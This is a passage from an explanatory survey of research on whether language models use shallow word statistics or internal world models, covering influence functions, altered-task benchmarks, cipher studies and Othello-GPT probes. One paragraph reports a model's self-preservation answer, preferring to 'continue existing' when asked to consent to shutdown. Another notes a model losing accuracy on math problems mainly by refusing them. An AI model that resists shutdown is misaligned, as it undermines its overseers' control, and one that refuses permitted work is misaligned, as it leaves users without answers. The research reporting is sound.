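One possible control is a comparison with people. In Jacobs and Grobol's data, human answers correlated with the 5-gram ranks at 0.177, compared with 0.44 for the largest Pythia model tested. People understand the sentences, so their figure gives some idea of how much correlation to expect from a system that does too. The gap suggests that Pythia relies on word statistics more than people do. But the baseline is rough, because a hundred answers per sentence give only a coarse estimate of how likely the rarer answers are, which lowers the human correlation, and because people may also be sensitive to word statistics.

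A better control would use texts in which the situation changes and the statistics don't. Consider these two versions of a short passage:

- Maria moved her keys from the fridge to the drawer. She now keeps her keys in the
- Maria moved her keys from the drawer to the fridge. She now keeps her keys in the

The two passages end with the same four words, so a 5-gram model makes the same prediction for both. They also contain the same words overall, so the frequency of "drawer" and its similarity to the average of the context are the same in both. The regression formula therefore predicts no difference. If a network favours "drawer" after the first passage and "fridge" after the second, none of the three measures can explain the change.

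Even this would not prove that the network keeps track of the keys, because a rule that copies the place mentioned last would also succeed. Experimenters would have to add versions in which that rule fails, and passages where the counts strongly favour a wrong answer, to find out whether the counts or any tracking of the keys has more influence on the output. Michaelov and colleagues cite earlier studies of this second kind, in which language models kept predicting common word sequences, or words related to the context, where these were wrong. In some cases larger models did this more. These results are stronger evidence for shallow statistics than any R² on ordinary text, though only for the sentences in those tests.

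Another control is to change the training text. If a network's answer depends on certain counts in that text, retraining it on text with different counts should change the answer.

### Estimating the effect of one document

Training a large model again for every document is out of the question, so researchers estimate what would happen. Influence functions, a technique that statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate how a trained model would change if its training data contained one more copy of a given example. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to models with up to 52 billion weights. The influence of a document $z$ on some quantity $f$, such as the log-probability of a particular answer, is

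$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. $\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on the document, and the minus sign turns it into the direction in which training on the document would move the weights. The Hessian, $H$, measures how steeply the average training loss rises when the weights move in each direction, so multiplying by $H^{-1}$ shrinks movement in the directions where that loss rises steeply. $\nabla f$ then converts the movement of the weights into a change in the answer's log-probability.

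Suppose a model's only weight is its estimate of the average of 100 numbers, which is currently 10, and its loss on each number is half the squared error. If we add another number, 12, the gradient of its loss is 10 - 12 = -2, and $H$ is 1, so the influence on the weight is 2. Dividing by the 100 examples gives a predicted rise of 0.02. The true new average is 1,012 divided by 101, or about 10.0198, so the predicted rise is very close to the true one.

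A language model has billions of weights, and $H$ would have a row and a column for each one, so it is too large to compute. Grosse and colleagues used a much simpler approximation of $H$, considered only the weights in the MLP layers, and searched only part of the training text. On their scale, an influence of 1 means that adding one more copy of a passage to the training text would multiply the probability of the whole answer by $e$, or about 2.7.

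Grosse and colleagues plotted influence scores for eight prompts. No training passage had an influence above 1 on any of them, and even scores above 0.1 were rare. Influence was uneven but widely spread. In the model with 22 billion weights, the most influential 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the prompt. The researchers conclude that typical outputs do not come from memorising a handful of passages.

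This is good evidence against recitation, but it does not favour internal models over shallow statistics. An n-gram count is a sum over every document that contains the n-gram, so a network that worked entirely from such counts would also draw a little from each of many documents.

The comparison between model sizes is more informative. One prompt asked an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant answered that it would prefer to "continue existing and learning". In a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training passages shared short phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing", but were about unrelated subjects like the history of the Anglican church. In a model with 52 billion weights, the top passage came from a science-fiction novel in which a ship's computer named Hal talks with a crew who are about to leave it behind. That passage has a similar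 theme to the answer but few words in common with it. The same pattern held for prompts about programming and mathematics. Both this pattern and the falling correlation with n-grams are what one would expect if larger models rely less on matching strings of words.

Another result, by contrast, points towards shallow statistics. A training passage had a substantial influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. The sentence "Paris is the capital of France" should therefore do little to help a model complete "The capital of France is". Order should matter if the model relies on statistics about which words follow which, but not if it stores the fact as a fact about France.

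These findings rely on influence functions, which often poorly predict the results of actually retraining a neural network. They come closer to approximating the effect of a small change that keeps the network near its current weights. Grosse and colleagues therefore expect them to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits during training. Learning an internal model may be such an event, so this is a serious limitation here. A document that helped a network form a general procedure early in training might have almost no measurable influence once the procedure exists.

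### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same technique to compare factual questions with questions that require simple mathematics. They ranked five million training documents by their influence on the answers of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones, such as calculating (7 - 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line through two points.

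The researchers searched the 500 most influential documents for each question and found the answer for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, they found it only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. Missing answers in the sample don't fully explain this, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, answers to the individual steps did occur among the five million documents, but outside the top 500.

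The documents that ranked highly for mathematical questions often showed how to solve that kind of problem. For the slope questions, the top 100 documents included code or formulas for calculating a slope in 16 of 20 cases with the smaller model and in all 20 with the larger one. A document that was influential for one slope question also tended to be influential for the others, whereas most factual questions had different influential documents. Similar formatting explains some of this overlap but not all of it, because the overlap mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning.

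Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning is unlike retrieval and more like a general strategy learned from worked examples. The claim that it is unlike retrieval is well supported for these simple problems. The main alternative, which they discuss, is that the models look up answers from rare documents missing from the sample, which covered only 2.5 billion tokens of a much larger training text. A model seems unlikely to need rare documents for sums with small numbers, but the sample can't rule this out.

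The second half needs more caution, because a bag of heuristics could produce the same pattern. A model would also learn a rule that favours answers from 150 to 180 for subtractions like 226 - 68 from many worked sums with other numbers, and those documents would influence its answers to many similar questions. Influence scores can show which documents taught the model to subtract, but not whether it learned column subtraction or the rough rules that Nikankin and colleagues found. Ruis and colleagues do not claim that the reasoning is robust, and they accept that models may retrieve answers in other cases.

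### Comparing tasks by distributional memorisation

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, asked a similar question without estimating influence. They paired phrases from questions with related phrases from the correct answers, then counted how often each pair occurred in the same training document. If $a$ is a phrase from the question and $b$ one from the answer, the counts give a probability:

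$$P(b \mid a) = \frac{\mathrm{count}(a, b)}{\mathrm{count}(a)}$$

Unlike an n-gram, such a pair can link phrases that are far apart. Wang and colleagues define "distributional memorization" as the rank correlation between these probabilities and those the language model gives the same phrases. This definition is broader than the usual meaning of memorisation.

Researchers tested how closely training-text statistics correlated with the outputs of Pythia models on four tasks. The correlation was strongest for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where it exceeded 0.35 and rose with model size. It was weaker for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and fell as the models grew. It was not statistically significant for translation or for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers conclude that answering factual questions depends more on memorisation, and translation and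 reasoning more on generalisation.

The ordering is plausible and fits what Ruis and colleagues found, but the numbers do not measure how much of the model's behaviour comes from shallow statistics and how much from internal models. Even the strongest result, a rank correlation of about 0.35, accounts for only about 12% of the variation in ranks. The correlation for trivia also faces the same objection as the n-gram results, since "France" and "Paris" occur together because Paris is the capital of France.

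The low values are even harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues define generalisation as the opposite of memorisation, so anything that weakens the correlation, including error, counts as generalisation. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems, so their results offer little evidence about how a successful model would solve them.

In a small intervention in the same paper, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the task instructions in wording that was either more or less common in the training text. The largest Pythia model answered 28.7% of the trivia questions correctly with the more common wording and 23.2% with the less common wording. On GSM8K, the less common wording gave slightly better results, but the differences were under two percentage points. This evidence is suggestive at best, because rewriting an instruction can change its clarity as well as its familiarity.

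### Checking the estimates by retraining

More recent work has gone back to retraining models without some of their training text, the experiment that influence functions were meant to replace. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. This shows whether the sentences mattered, and the researchers could then check whether influence functions would have picked them out.

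For grammar, removing the sentences often had a large effect. One test concerned words like "anymore", which are natural in "I'm not playing anymore" but not in "I'm playing anymore". The largest model's accuracy on this test fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Removing the training sentences most related to a fact had a surprisingly small effect on accuracy. The researchers removed every sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with sentences that mentioned only one of them if the name was not too common. In a model trained on Wikipedia, accuracy fell by 3.2 points, from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model got 261 facts wrong that it had previously got right, but it also got some new ones right. For example, removing "Warsaw" also removed a competing answer when the model had to name the capital of the Czech Republic. Because the effects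 of different training sentences interact, even retraining does not cleanly separate how much each one contributes.

Influence functions identified the relevant sentences better than chance, but their accuracy varied with the type of test item. With the best method, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences per item contained the right pattern for one type of sentence beginning with "there", but only 30% did for reflexives such as "himself", which a simple keyword search found every time. For facts, the figure was at most 35%. In the Wikipedia model, two thirds of the top sentences mentioned only half of the fact, for example Paris without France. A high influence score may therefore mean only that a document made a name more familiar to the model.

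This makes the absolute figures that Ruis and colleagues reported less reliable, since some documents containing the answer may have mattered despite ranking low. It affects their contrast between facts and mathematics less, because they used the same method for both. Sindlinger and colleagues also worked with much smaller models and trained each only once, so their error rates may not carry over.

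Models can also learn a grammatical pattern from related sentences that do not contain it. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ranked training sentences by their influence on 15 points of grammar. Most of the top 60,000 sentences for each point did not contain the construction in question. For 14 of the 15, these indirect examples shared less wording with the test sentences than the direct examples did, so overlapping words do not explain their influence. Removing the most influential indirect examples and retraining lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. The models had evidently learned something more general than which words follow which. But a rule of grammar is still a regularity of text, and a network can learn it without representing the situation that a sentence describes.

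*DataDignity* (2026) introduces a benchmark that uses 3,537 encyclopaedia articles about invented subjects as training data. A model can't have read about these subjects anywhere else. The benchmark also includes decoy documents that resemble an article without supporting the answer, so a method that only matches topics or words will fail. In *Don't Forget!*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) divide changes in a model's loss among training documents and layers, though so far they have applied this only to verbatim memorisation.

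*How2Everything* (2026) reports perhaps the most direct test of whether memorising a text helps with a task. The researchers trained two Olmo 3 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, further on documents containing practical instructions, with each document appearing between zero and ten times. They then asked the models to write out the procedures. Ten exposures reduced the smaller model's perplexity on the documents from 10.4 to 1.4. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that a model is choosing between, so the model had nearly memorised the documents. Its scores for writing the procedures improved only modestly, and not steadily with the number of exposures.

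## What happens when familiar tasks are altered

Experimenters can test what a model relies on by altering a task it does well. They keep the rule for solving the task but change the wording or one of the conditions, so that remembered answers and habits learned from ordinary text no longer fit. If accuracy holds up, the model has apparently learned something general. If accuracy falls, the size of the drop is supposed to show how much the model relied on familiar material. Retraining a model to see which texts it depends on is expensive, and outsiders cannot do it with a closed model such as GPT-4, whose weights and training data OpenAI has not published. Altering a task requires only prompts and answers, so this method has supplied most of the evidence that outsiders have about models of GPT-4's size.

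### Addition in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested four models, including GPT-4, on altered versions of 11 familiar tasks. They describe a task as a function $f_w(x)$, where $x$ is the question and $w$ is the conditions under which to answer it. For ordinary addition, $w$ includes counting in base 10. Column addition works in any base, but the point at which one carries depends on the base. In base 10, 27 + 35 is 62. In base 9 it is 63, because 7 + 5 makes one nine and three units, so one writes 3 and carries 1. A model that uses the general procedure should be about as accurate in base 9 as in base 10. A model that relies on stored sums, or on rough rules tuned to base-10 answers, will usually get the base-9 answer wrong.

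When prompted to think step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. The researchers also checked that it understood base 9 by asking simpler questions, such as which number follows 18 (the answer is 20). GPT-4 answered 90% of these correctly, so misunderstanding probably explains only a small part of the drop.

| Base | Accuracy with no worked examples (%) | Accuracy with 16 worked examples (%) |
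|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 38.6 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 74.0 | 88.7 |

Other tasks showed similar drops. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a four-move chess opening is legal fell from 87.8% to 53.6% when the knights and bishops swapped starting places. Guessing would score 50%. Its accuracy at predicting what a Python program prints fell from 73.5% to 24.8% when list numbering started at one instead of zero. Its accuracy fell less on logic puzzles whose premises contradicted common sense, from 98.8% to 82.7%.

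Difficulty could account for some of this, since sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average. But GPT-4 did worse in base 9 than in either base 8 or base 10. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, while 9 and 11 are rare, so familiarity seems to matter too.

Dividing GPT-4's base-9 score (38.6%) by its base-10 score (98.2%) doesn't measure how much of its addition comes from a general procedure. The result is 39%, but it rises to 88% when the prompt contains 16 worked examples, although the weights are identical. The base-9 score also doesn't show how GPT-4 adds in base 10. GPT-4 might use a general procedure only for unusual bases and a separate set of rules for all ordinary sums, in which case the general procedure would contribute nothing to the 98.2%.

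A correct answer in an unusual base also doesn't show which method a model used. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reproduces model answers to the base-7 sum 66 + 50. One answer converts the numbers to 48 and 35 in base 10, adds them to get 83, and converts the result back to 146 in base 7. Another adds the columns directly in base 7 and also gets 146. The first method relies on ordinary base-10 addition, which the change of base was meant to make useless.

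Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist. In their tests, going from two-digit to four-digit numbers lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. They attribute the slower decline in base 10 to memorisation. Memorised answers are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers. A model that had learned rules that work only in base 10 would show the same pattern without storing so many answers.

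### School problems with new names and numbers

A smaller change keeps every rule and replaces only the details. Suppose Sam picks 12 apples and eats 3 in a test problem. A model trained on an online copy of the test might recall the answer, but not if the problem is changed so that Lena picks 47 pears and eats 19. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues built a benchmark called GSM-Symbolic this way, turning 100 of the school maths problems in GSM8K into templates and generating 50 variants of each. Accuracy fell across the 25 models they tested, and they concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. In a harder version they inserted irrelevant clauses, which lowered accuracy by as much as 65%, according to *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026).

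Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main test, without the irrelevant clauses, on 20 of the models with public weights. The 50 variants of one problem tend to be easy or hard together, so 5,000 answers contain much less information than answers to 5,000 independent questions would. Their statistical model therefore gives each problem its own baseline difficulty. With this adjustment, only 8 of the 20 models performed significantly differently on the variants than on the originals.

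They also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals. Once they allowed for this, the difference was no longer significant in four of the eight models. In Microsoft's phi-2, the drop persisted when they reworded the worked examples but disappeared when the model wrote a short program and a computer did the sums. Phi-2 could apparently work out what to calculate but was weak at doing the calculations. Only two models, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, showed a drop for which Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than patterns learned in training.

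A result that isn't significant may still be real. There are only 100 original problems, and a model that solves 80% of them has a standard error of four points, so a real drop of three points will often not be significant. However, small drops in nearly every model aren't convincing even when taken together, because all the models faced the same 100 problems. If the originals happen to have easier numbers, all the models will do better on them for a reason unrelated to familiarity. The re-analysis therefore makes the original conclusion much weaker, but it doesn't show that familiarity had no effect.

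### Smaller drops in newer models

Changes of wording and format now cause smaller drops in performance. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) alters the same 100 problems in several ways and to several degrees. Only the performance of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, collapsed when the problems included distracting material. The stronger models handled most format changes and paraphrases.

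*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 transformations to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Accuracy fell by an average of only 3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models with public weights did much worse, and some, including Qwen3, fell to zero on certain transformations. Accuracy fell by 52% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but mostly because it refused to answer, so the drop is weak evidence of how it solves the problems it accepts.

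The small drops for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are good evidence that these models don't depend on the usual layout. They are weaker evidence against memorisation, because changing how a problem looks normally leaves its answer the same. The competition problems date from 2024 and 2025, so a model could have seen them in training, recognised them in their new form and recalled the answers. Changing the base of a sum avoids this because it changes the answer.

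In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight reasoning models with public weights on arithmetic in unusual bases. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out long chains of steps before answering. Each model had 32 attempts at every problem, with numbers of up to ten digits. Every model solved all the base-10 additions, but they failed to solve an average of 40% of the base-7 multiplications. This comparison changes the operation as well as the base, so the 40% doesn't measure the effect of unfamiliarity alone.

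The effect of retrying is more revealing. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, solved 8% of three-digit base-7 additions at the first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts. Each sum has several hundred possible answers, so random guessing would seldom succeed even with 32 tries. The model evidently had some way of doing base-7 addition that usually went wrong, which one could miss by looking only at the first-attempt score.

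None of these studies repeats the base-9 test on a frontier model. The best models of early 2026 depended much less on wording and format than the models of 2023 and 2024, but this does not show that they would do equally well when the rules change.

### Three influences on a simple cipher

When a model does worse on a single altered task, the drop could have several causes. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) varied several features of one task independently, and is probably the closest anyone has come to decomposing a large model's behaviour without looking inside it. The task was to decode shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of three, "dog" becomes "grj", and decoding moves each letter back three places.

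The design allowed them to separate three influences:

- **Output probability.** The hidden word could be common, such as "shrines", or a nonsense string such as "xcbrouw". A model that leans towards likely text should do better on the common words.
- **Memorisation.** A shift of 13, known as rot-13, is by far the most frequent online, because some forums use it to hide spoilers. A model that relies on familiar examples should do unusually well at 13.
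- **Noisy reasoning.** If a model counts through the alphabet and sometimes slips, accuracy should fall as the number of steps rises. One can decode a shift of 25 by moving back 25 places or forward one, so a shift of $k$ needs $\min(k, 26-k)$ steps.

A system that followed the rule perfectly would score 100% for any word and any shift. GPT-4 scored close to zero on most shifts when it had to answer immediately, and averaged 32% when it wrote out each letter in turn. It was almost perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so it could do the arithmetic that decoding requires but didn't apply it reliably to letters.

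Its accuracy with letters showed all three influences. It fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25, as one would expect from a system that counts in the shorter direction and makes mistakes. It also jumped at 13, although 13 requires more steps than any other shift. And it was much higher for common words. The researchers tested these effects with a logistic regression, which predicts the probability $p$ of a correct answer:

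$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1 \log P_{\text{in}} + b_2 \log P_{\text{out}} + b_3 f_k + b_4 k + b_5 \min(k, 26-k)$$

$P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{out}}$ are the probabilities GPT-2 assigns to the coded text and to the correct answer, and $f_k$ is how often the shift $k$ occurs in a large collection of web text. Every factor except $P_{\text{in}}$ had a highly significant effect. Prabhakar and colleagues do not report how much of the accuracy each factor accounts for, and this can't be inferred from significance alone.

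Their counts for two of the shifts do make a rough division possible. Each figure below is GPT-4's accuracy on 100 examples.

| Hidden text | Shift of 4 | Shift of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Common words | 53% | 70% |
| Nonsense strings | 8% | 26% |

Replacing nonsense with common words adds 45 points with a shift of 4 and 44 points with a shift of 13. Changing the shift from 4 to 13 adds 17 points for common words and 18 for nonsense. The two effects are almost exactly additive, so it is reasonable to attribute about 72% of the 62-point gap between the worst and best cases to the probability of the word and 28% to the change of shift.

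This is strictly a share, but only of the difference between two conditions, and it leaves out the 8% that GPT-4 scored in the worst case. Changing the shift also has two opposing effects, because 13 is more familiar than 4 but takes more steps. Familiarity alone therefore probably contributes more than 17 points. The additivity also depends on the scale. On the log-odds scale that the regression uses, changing the shift has about twice as large an effect for nonsense as for common words.

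GPT-4's written steps partly show how the influences combine. With a shift of 4 and a common word, it got at least one letter wrong in its steps but still gave the right final answer in 34 of 100 cases. With nonsense strings this happened once. GPT-4 seems to have corrected its spelling towards a likely word, which helps when the answer is common and causes errors when it is rare. With a shift of 13, the figures rose to 55 for common words and 19 for nonsense strings, and the researchers suggest that GPT-4 had also memorised a direct route from the coded text to the answer. When they told it to think silently and write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter, its accuracy fell to about what it had been without any steps, so it needed the written letters.

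*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) isolates a model's expectations more directly. Its prompts are random strings, for which all 26 shifts (counting zero) are equally plausible, so a consistent bias towards certain shifts cannot come from the prompt.

### What an unchanged score can hide

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was one of the first reasoning models, and it was much better than GPT-4 at rare versions of common tasks. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) asked it to form acronyms from the first letters of a list of words, which is a common task, and from the second letters, which is rare. It scored 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one, but used far more tokens on the rare one. Familiarity therefore still affected how much computation o1 used, even though the accuracy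 scores alone would suggest that it did not depend on familiarity.

In other tasks the drop appeared only when the researchers made the examples harder. o1 sorted words into alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order about equally well until all the words began with the same letter, when it did substantially better at alphabetical order. It decoded ciphers with shifts of 12 and 13 equally well when the hidden text was highly probable, but did better with 13 when the text was less probable. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable texts to 92% for the most probable. A score near 100% on both versions of a task may mean that the test is too easy to show a difference.

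Even if a hard test found no drop in performance between the familiar and altered versions of a task, it would not show that the model uses one mechanism for both, although that would be the simplest explanation. The model could have a separate mechanism for each version, or enough heuristics to cover both.

The same limit applies to the new mathematical results that AI systems found in 2026. A system can't recite a proof that nobody has written, so these results rule out recall of the finished answer, but they don't show how the system found it. An internal model of the mathematical objects could have guided the search. Heuristics that suggest mostly useless steps could also have found the proofs, given enough attempts and a reliable way to check them.

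### Testing how a model learns a new task

Another way to alter a task is to teach the model something new and see how it generalises. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) use a version of this method, which they call an inductive bias probe, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise from a few examples in one way rather than another. If a network has learned to track the state of some domain, it should use that state when it learns a new task in the same domain.

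Their simplest domain is a row of five positions. A walker starts at position 1 and at each step moves right, moves left or stays put. The network sees only the list of moves. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. The probe then works as follows:

1. Train a network to predict the next move in many such sequences.
2. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and label 100 example sequences accordingly.
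3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these examples and have it label new sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
5. Compare the labels that the copies give to pairs of new sequences.

Because the labels are random, they contain no information except through the positions. Let $\phi(x)$ be the state after sequence $x$ and $\hat m_D(x)$ the label it receives from the copy that learned from dataset $D$. The researchers compute two quantities:

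$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x_i) = \hat m_D(x_j) \mid \phi(x_i) = \phi(x_j)\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x_i) = \hat m_D(x_j) \mid \phi(x_i) \neq \phi(x_j)\big)$$

R-IB measures whether the network gives the same label to sequences that end in the same state. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes between states, by not always giving the same label to sequences that end in different ones. Both are necessary, since a network that gave every sequence the same label would score perfectly on R-IB without distinguishing any states. After rescaling, 1 is a perfect score and 0 is what an uninformative model would get.

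| Network | Five positions, R-IB | Five positions, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, not pretrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba, pretrained | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The pretrained transformer's top predictions were always legal moves along the row, but its R-IB was only 0.48. The LSTM, an older design that updates a running summary after each token, did much better. All the networks did well with fewer positions. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Chang describes the bias towards the true state as "pretty good" with two or three positions and says it weakens as the number grows.

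In Othello, the pretrained transformer again predicted legal moves almost every time, but it scored no better on the probe than a transformer with no pretraining. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group together boards that allow the same next moves. Among pairs of different boards, the transformer's D-IB was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. Grouping boards this way is a plausible shortcut, because predicting the next legal move doesn't require any finer distinction.

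Another of their results suggests that the transformer learned more than a little about the board. They trained the networks to judge which colour has more tiles, which depends on the whole board, and the transformer was 96% accurate with pretraining and 75% without it. Something it had learned from predicting moves clearly helped it answer a new question about the position.

One possible reason for the mismatch is that the probe gives every board an independent random label, even if two boards differ by a single tile. A network that represents the board square by square would tend to give similar boards similar labels. This is a sensible way to generalise about Othello, but it makes random labels harder to learn and so lowers the network's D-IB. A network with a low score may therefore still represent the board well, as studies that probe such networks' activations report.

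### Planetary orbits and a reply

In the best-known experiment from this work, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were extremely accurate, with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned copies of the model to compute simple functions of a solar system's state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

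They then asked for the gravitational force, which follows Newton's law:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

A planet's path barely depends on its own mass, so the path alone is not enough to calculate the force. The fine-tuning data therefore included two known forces from each test orbit. The researchers used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find out which law the network's answers followed. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all physically meaningless. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A simple method given the true state recovered Newton's law on all five samples, so the task was feasible.

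The researchers also ran a small test on three general-purpose reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the force at the others. Most of the results were poor, but the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, so the models had to infer what the quantity was before they could use any physics they had learned.

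A 2026 reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, traces the orbit transformer's failure to how its makers trained it. They had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network had to learn from data which bins are close together in space. The reply instead has the network predict numbers directly, and trains it to correct for small errors in the positions it receives. With both changes, the network learned an internal model of the orbits, but it fitted the parameters of an ellipse, as Kepler did, and did not compute Newton's gravitational forces. It computed those forces only when the researchers also imposed temporal locality, which makes the network rely on recent positions rather than the whole past orbit.

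This shows that the failure was not inherent in transformers or in learning by prediction. It is weaker evidence that ordinary training would succeed, because the researchers already knew the right answer when they chose their changes. Vafa and colleagues had also tried predicting continuous coordinates, but preferred bins because they worked better. Nobody imposes temporal locality on a language model that learns physics from text, and the reply does not address Othello or the row of positions.

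The reply also implies that a network can score low on the probe and still have an internal model. A network that computes the ellipse of each orbit and predicts from it has such a model, but would do badly on a test for masses and forces. The probe can only compare a network with a world model that the experimenter has specified in advance, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge. A network that fails may be using shallow statistics, a coarser version of the state or a different internal model.

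## Reading and editing internal states

Vafa and colleagues' inductive bias test measures only how a network learns a new task. Researchers can also look for a representation of the Othello board in a network's activations. They train a probe to read the board from the activations, then edit the activations so that the probe reads a different board, and check whether the network's output changes to match.

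### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network that has read a list of Othello moves represents what is on square E4. The researcher runs the network on thousands of partial games and records the activations at one layer, which in Othello-GPT are 512 numbers per move. A simulator supplies the true contents of E4: black, white or empty. The researcher then trains a small classifier to predict the contents from the 512 numbers, without changing the network itself, and tests it on new games. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

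$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations and $W$ is a table of learned numbers with one row for each possible answer. Each answer's score is a weighted sum of the activations, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as it does with logits. A nonlinear probe has a layer of neurons between the activations and the scores, so it can detect more complicated relationships.

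A nonlinear probe can also compute some of what it appears to read from the network. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Melanie Mitchell points out that the activations might contain only a compressed copy of the moves. A powerful enough probe could decode the moves and work out the board from them, and the researcher would wrongly credit the network. One check is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. Another is to train it on arbitrary labels, which shows how much it can memorise.

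Even an accurate linear probe shows only that information is present in a network's activations. After "The keys to the cabinet", the activations may well record both that "keys" is plural and that "cabinet" is singular. A probe could read both facts, whichever noun the network uses to choose the verb. To find out which noun it uses, a researcher has to intervene, for example by changing the recorded number of "keys" to singular and leaving that of "cabinet" alone. If the network then switches from "are" to "is", it was using the number of "keys". If nothing changes, the probe may have found information that the network doesn't use.

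### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the discs' current colours, which a list of moves does not include.

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. They also trained a new network without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, then tested it on games that began with that move. Its error rate was 0.02%, so memorising games does not by itself explain the accuracy.

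Linear probes trained to classify squares as black, white or empty misread at least 20% of them at every layer. Nonlinear probes misread only 1.7% at the best layer. They misread more than 25% on an untrained network, so the probes alone don't explain the low error rate.

The researchers then chose one disc, changed its colour in the target position, and adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's output matched the new position. If Othello-GPT uses this representation, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. Li and colleagues took as many top predictions as there were legal moves, and counted as errors both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves left out. Judged against the edited board, the predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The method worked equally well for positions that no legal game can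 reach, which makes it hard to argue that the network was recalling similar positions from training.

A single edit was often not enough. In one example, the researchers changed a disc at one layer and the next layer changed it back, so they had to repeat the edit at each later layer. The moves were still in the input, so the network could presumably recompute the disc's original colour from them.

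Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it is black or white. With these labels, the accuracy of linear probes rose from 75% to 99.6% at the best layer.

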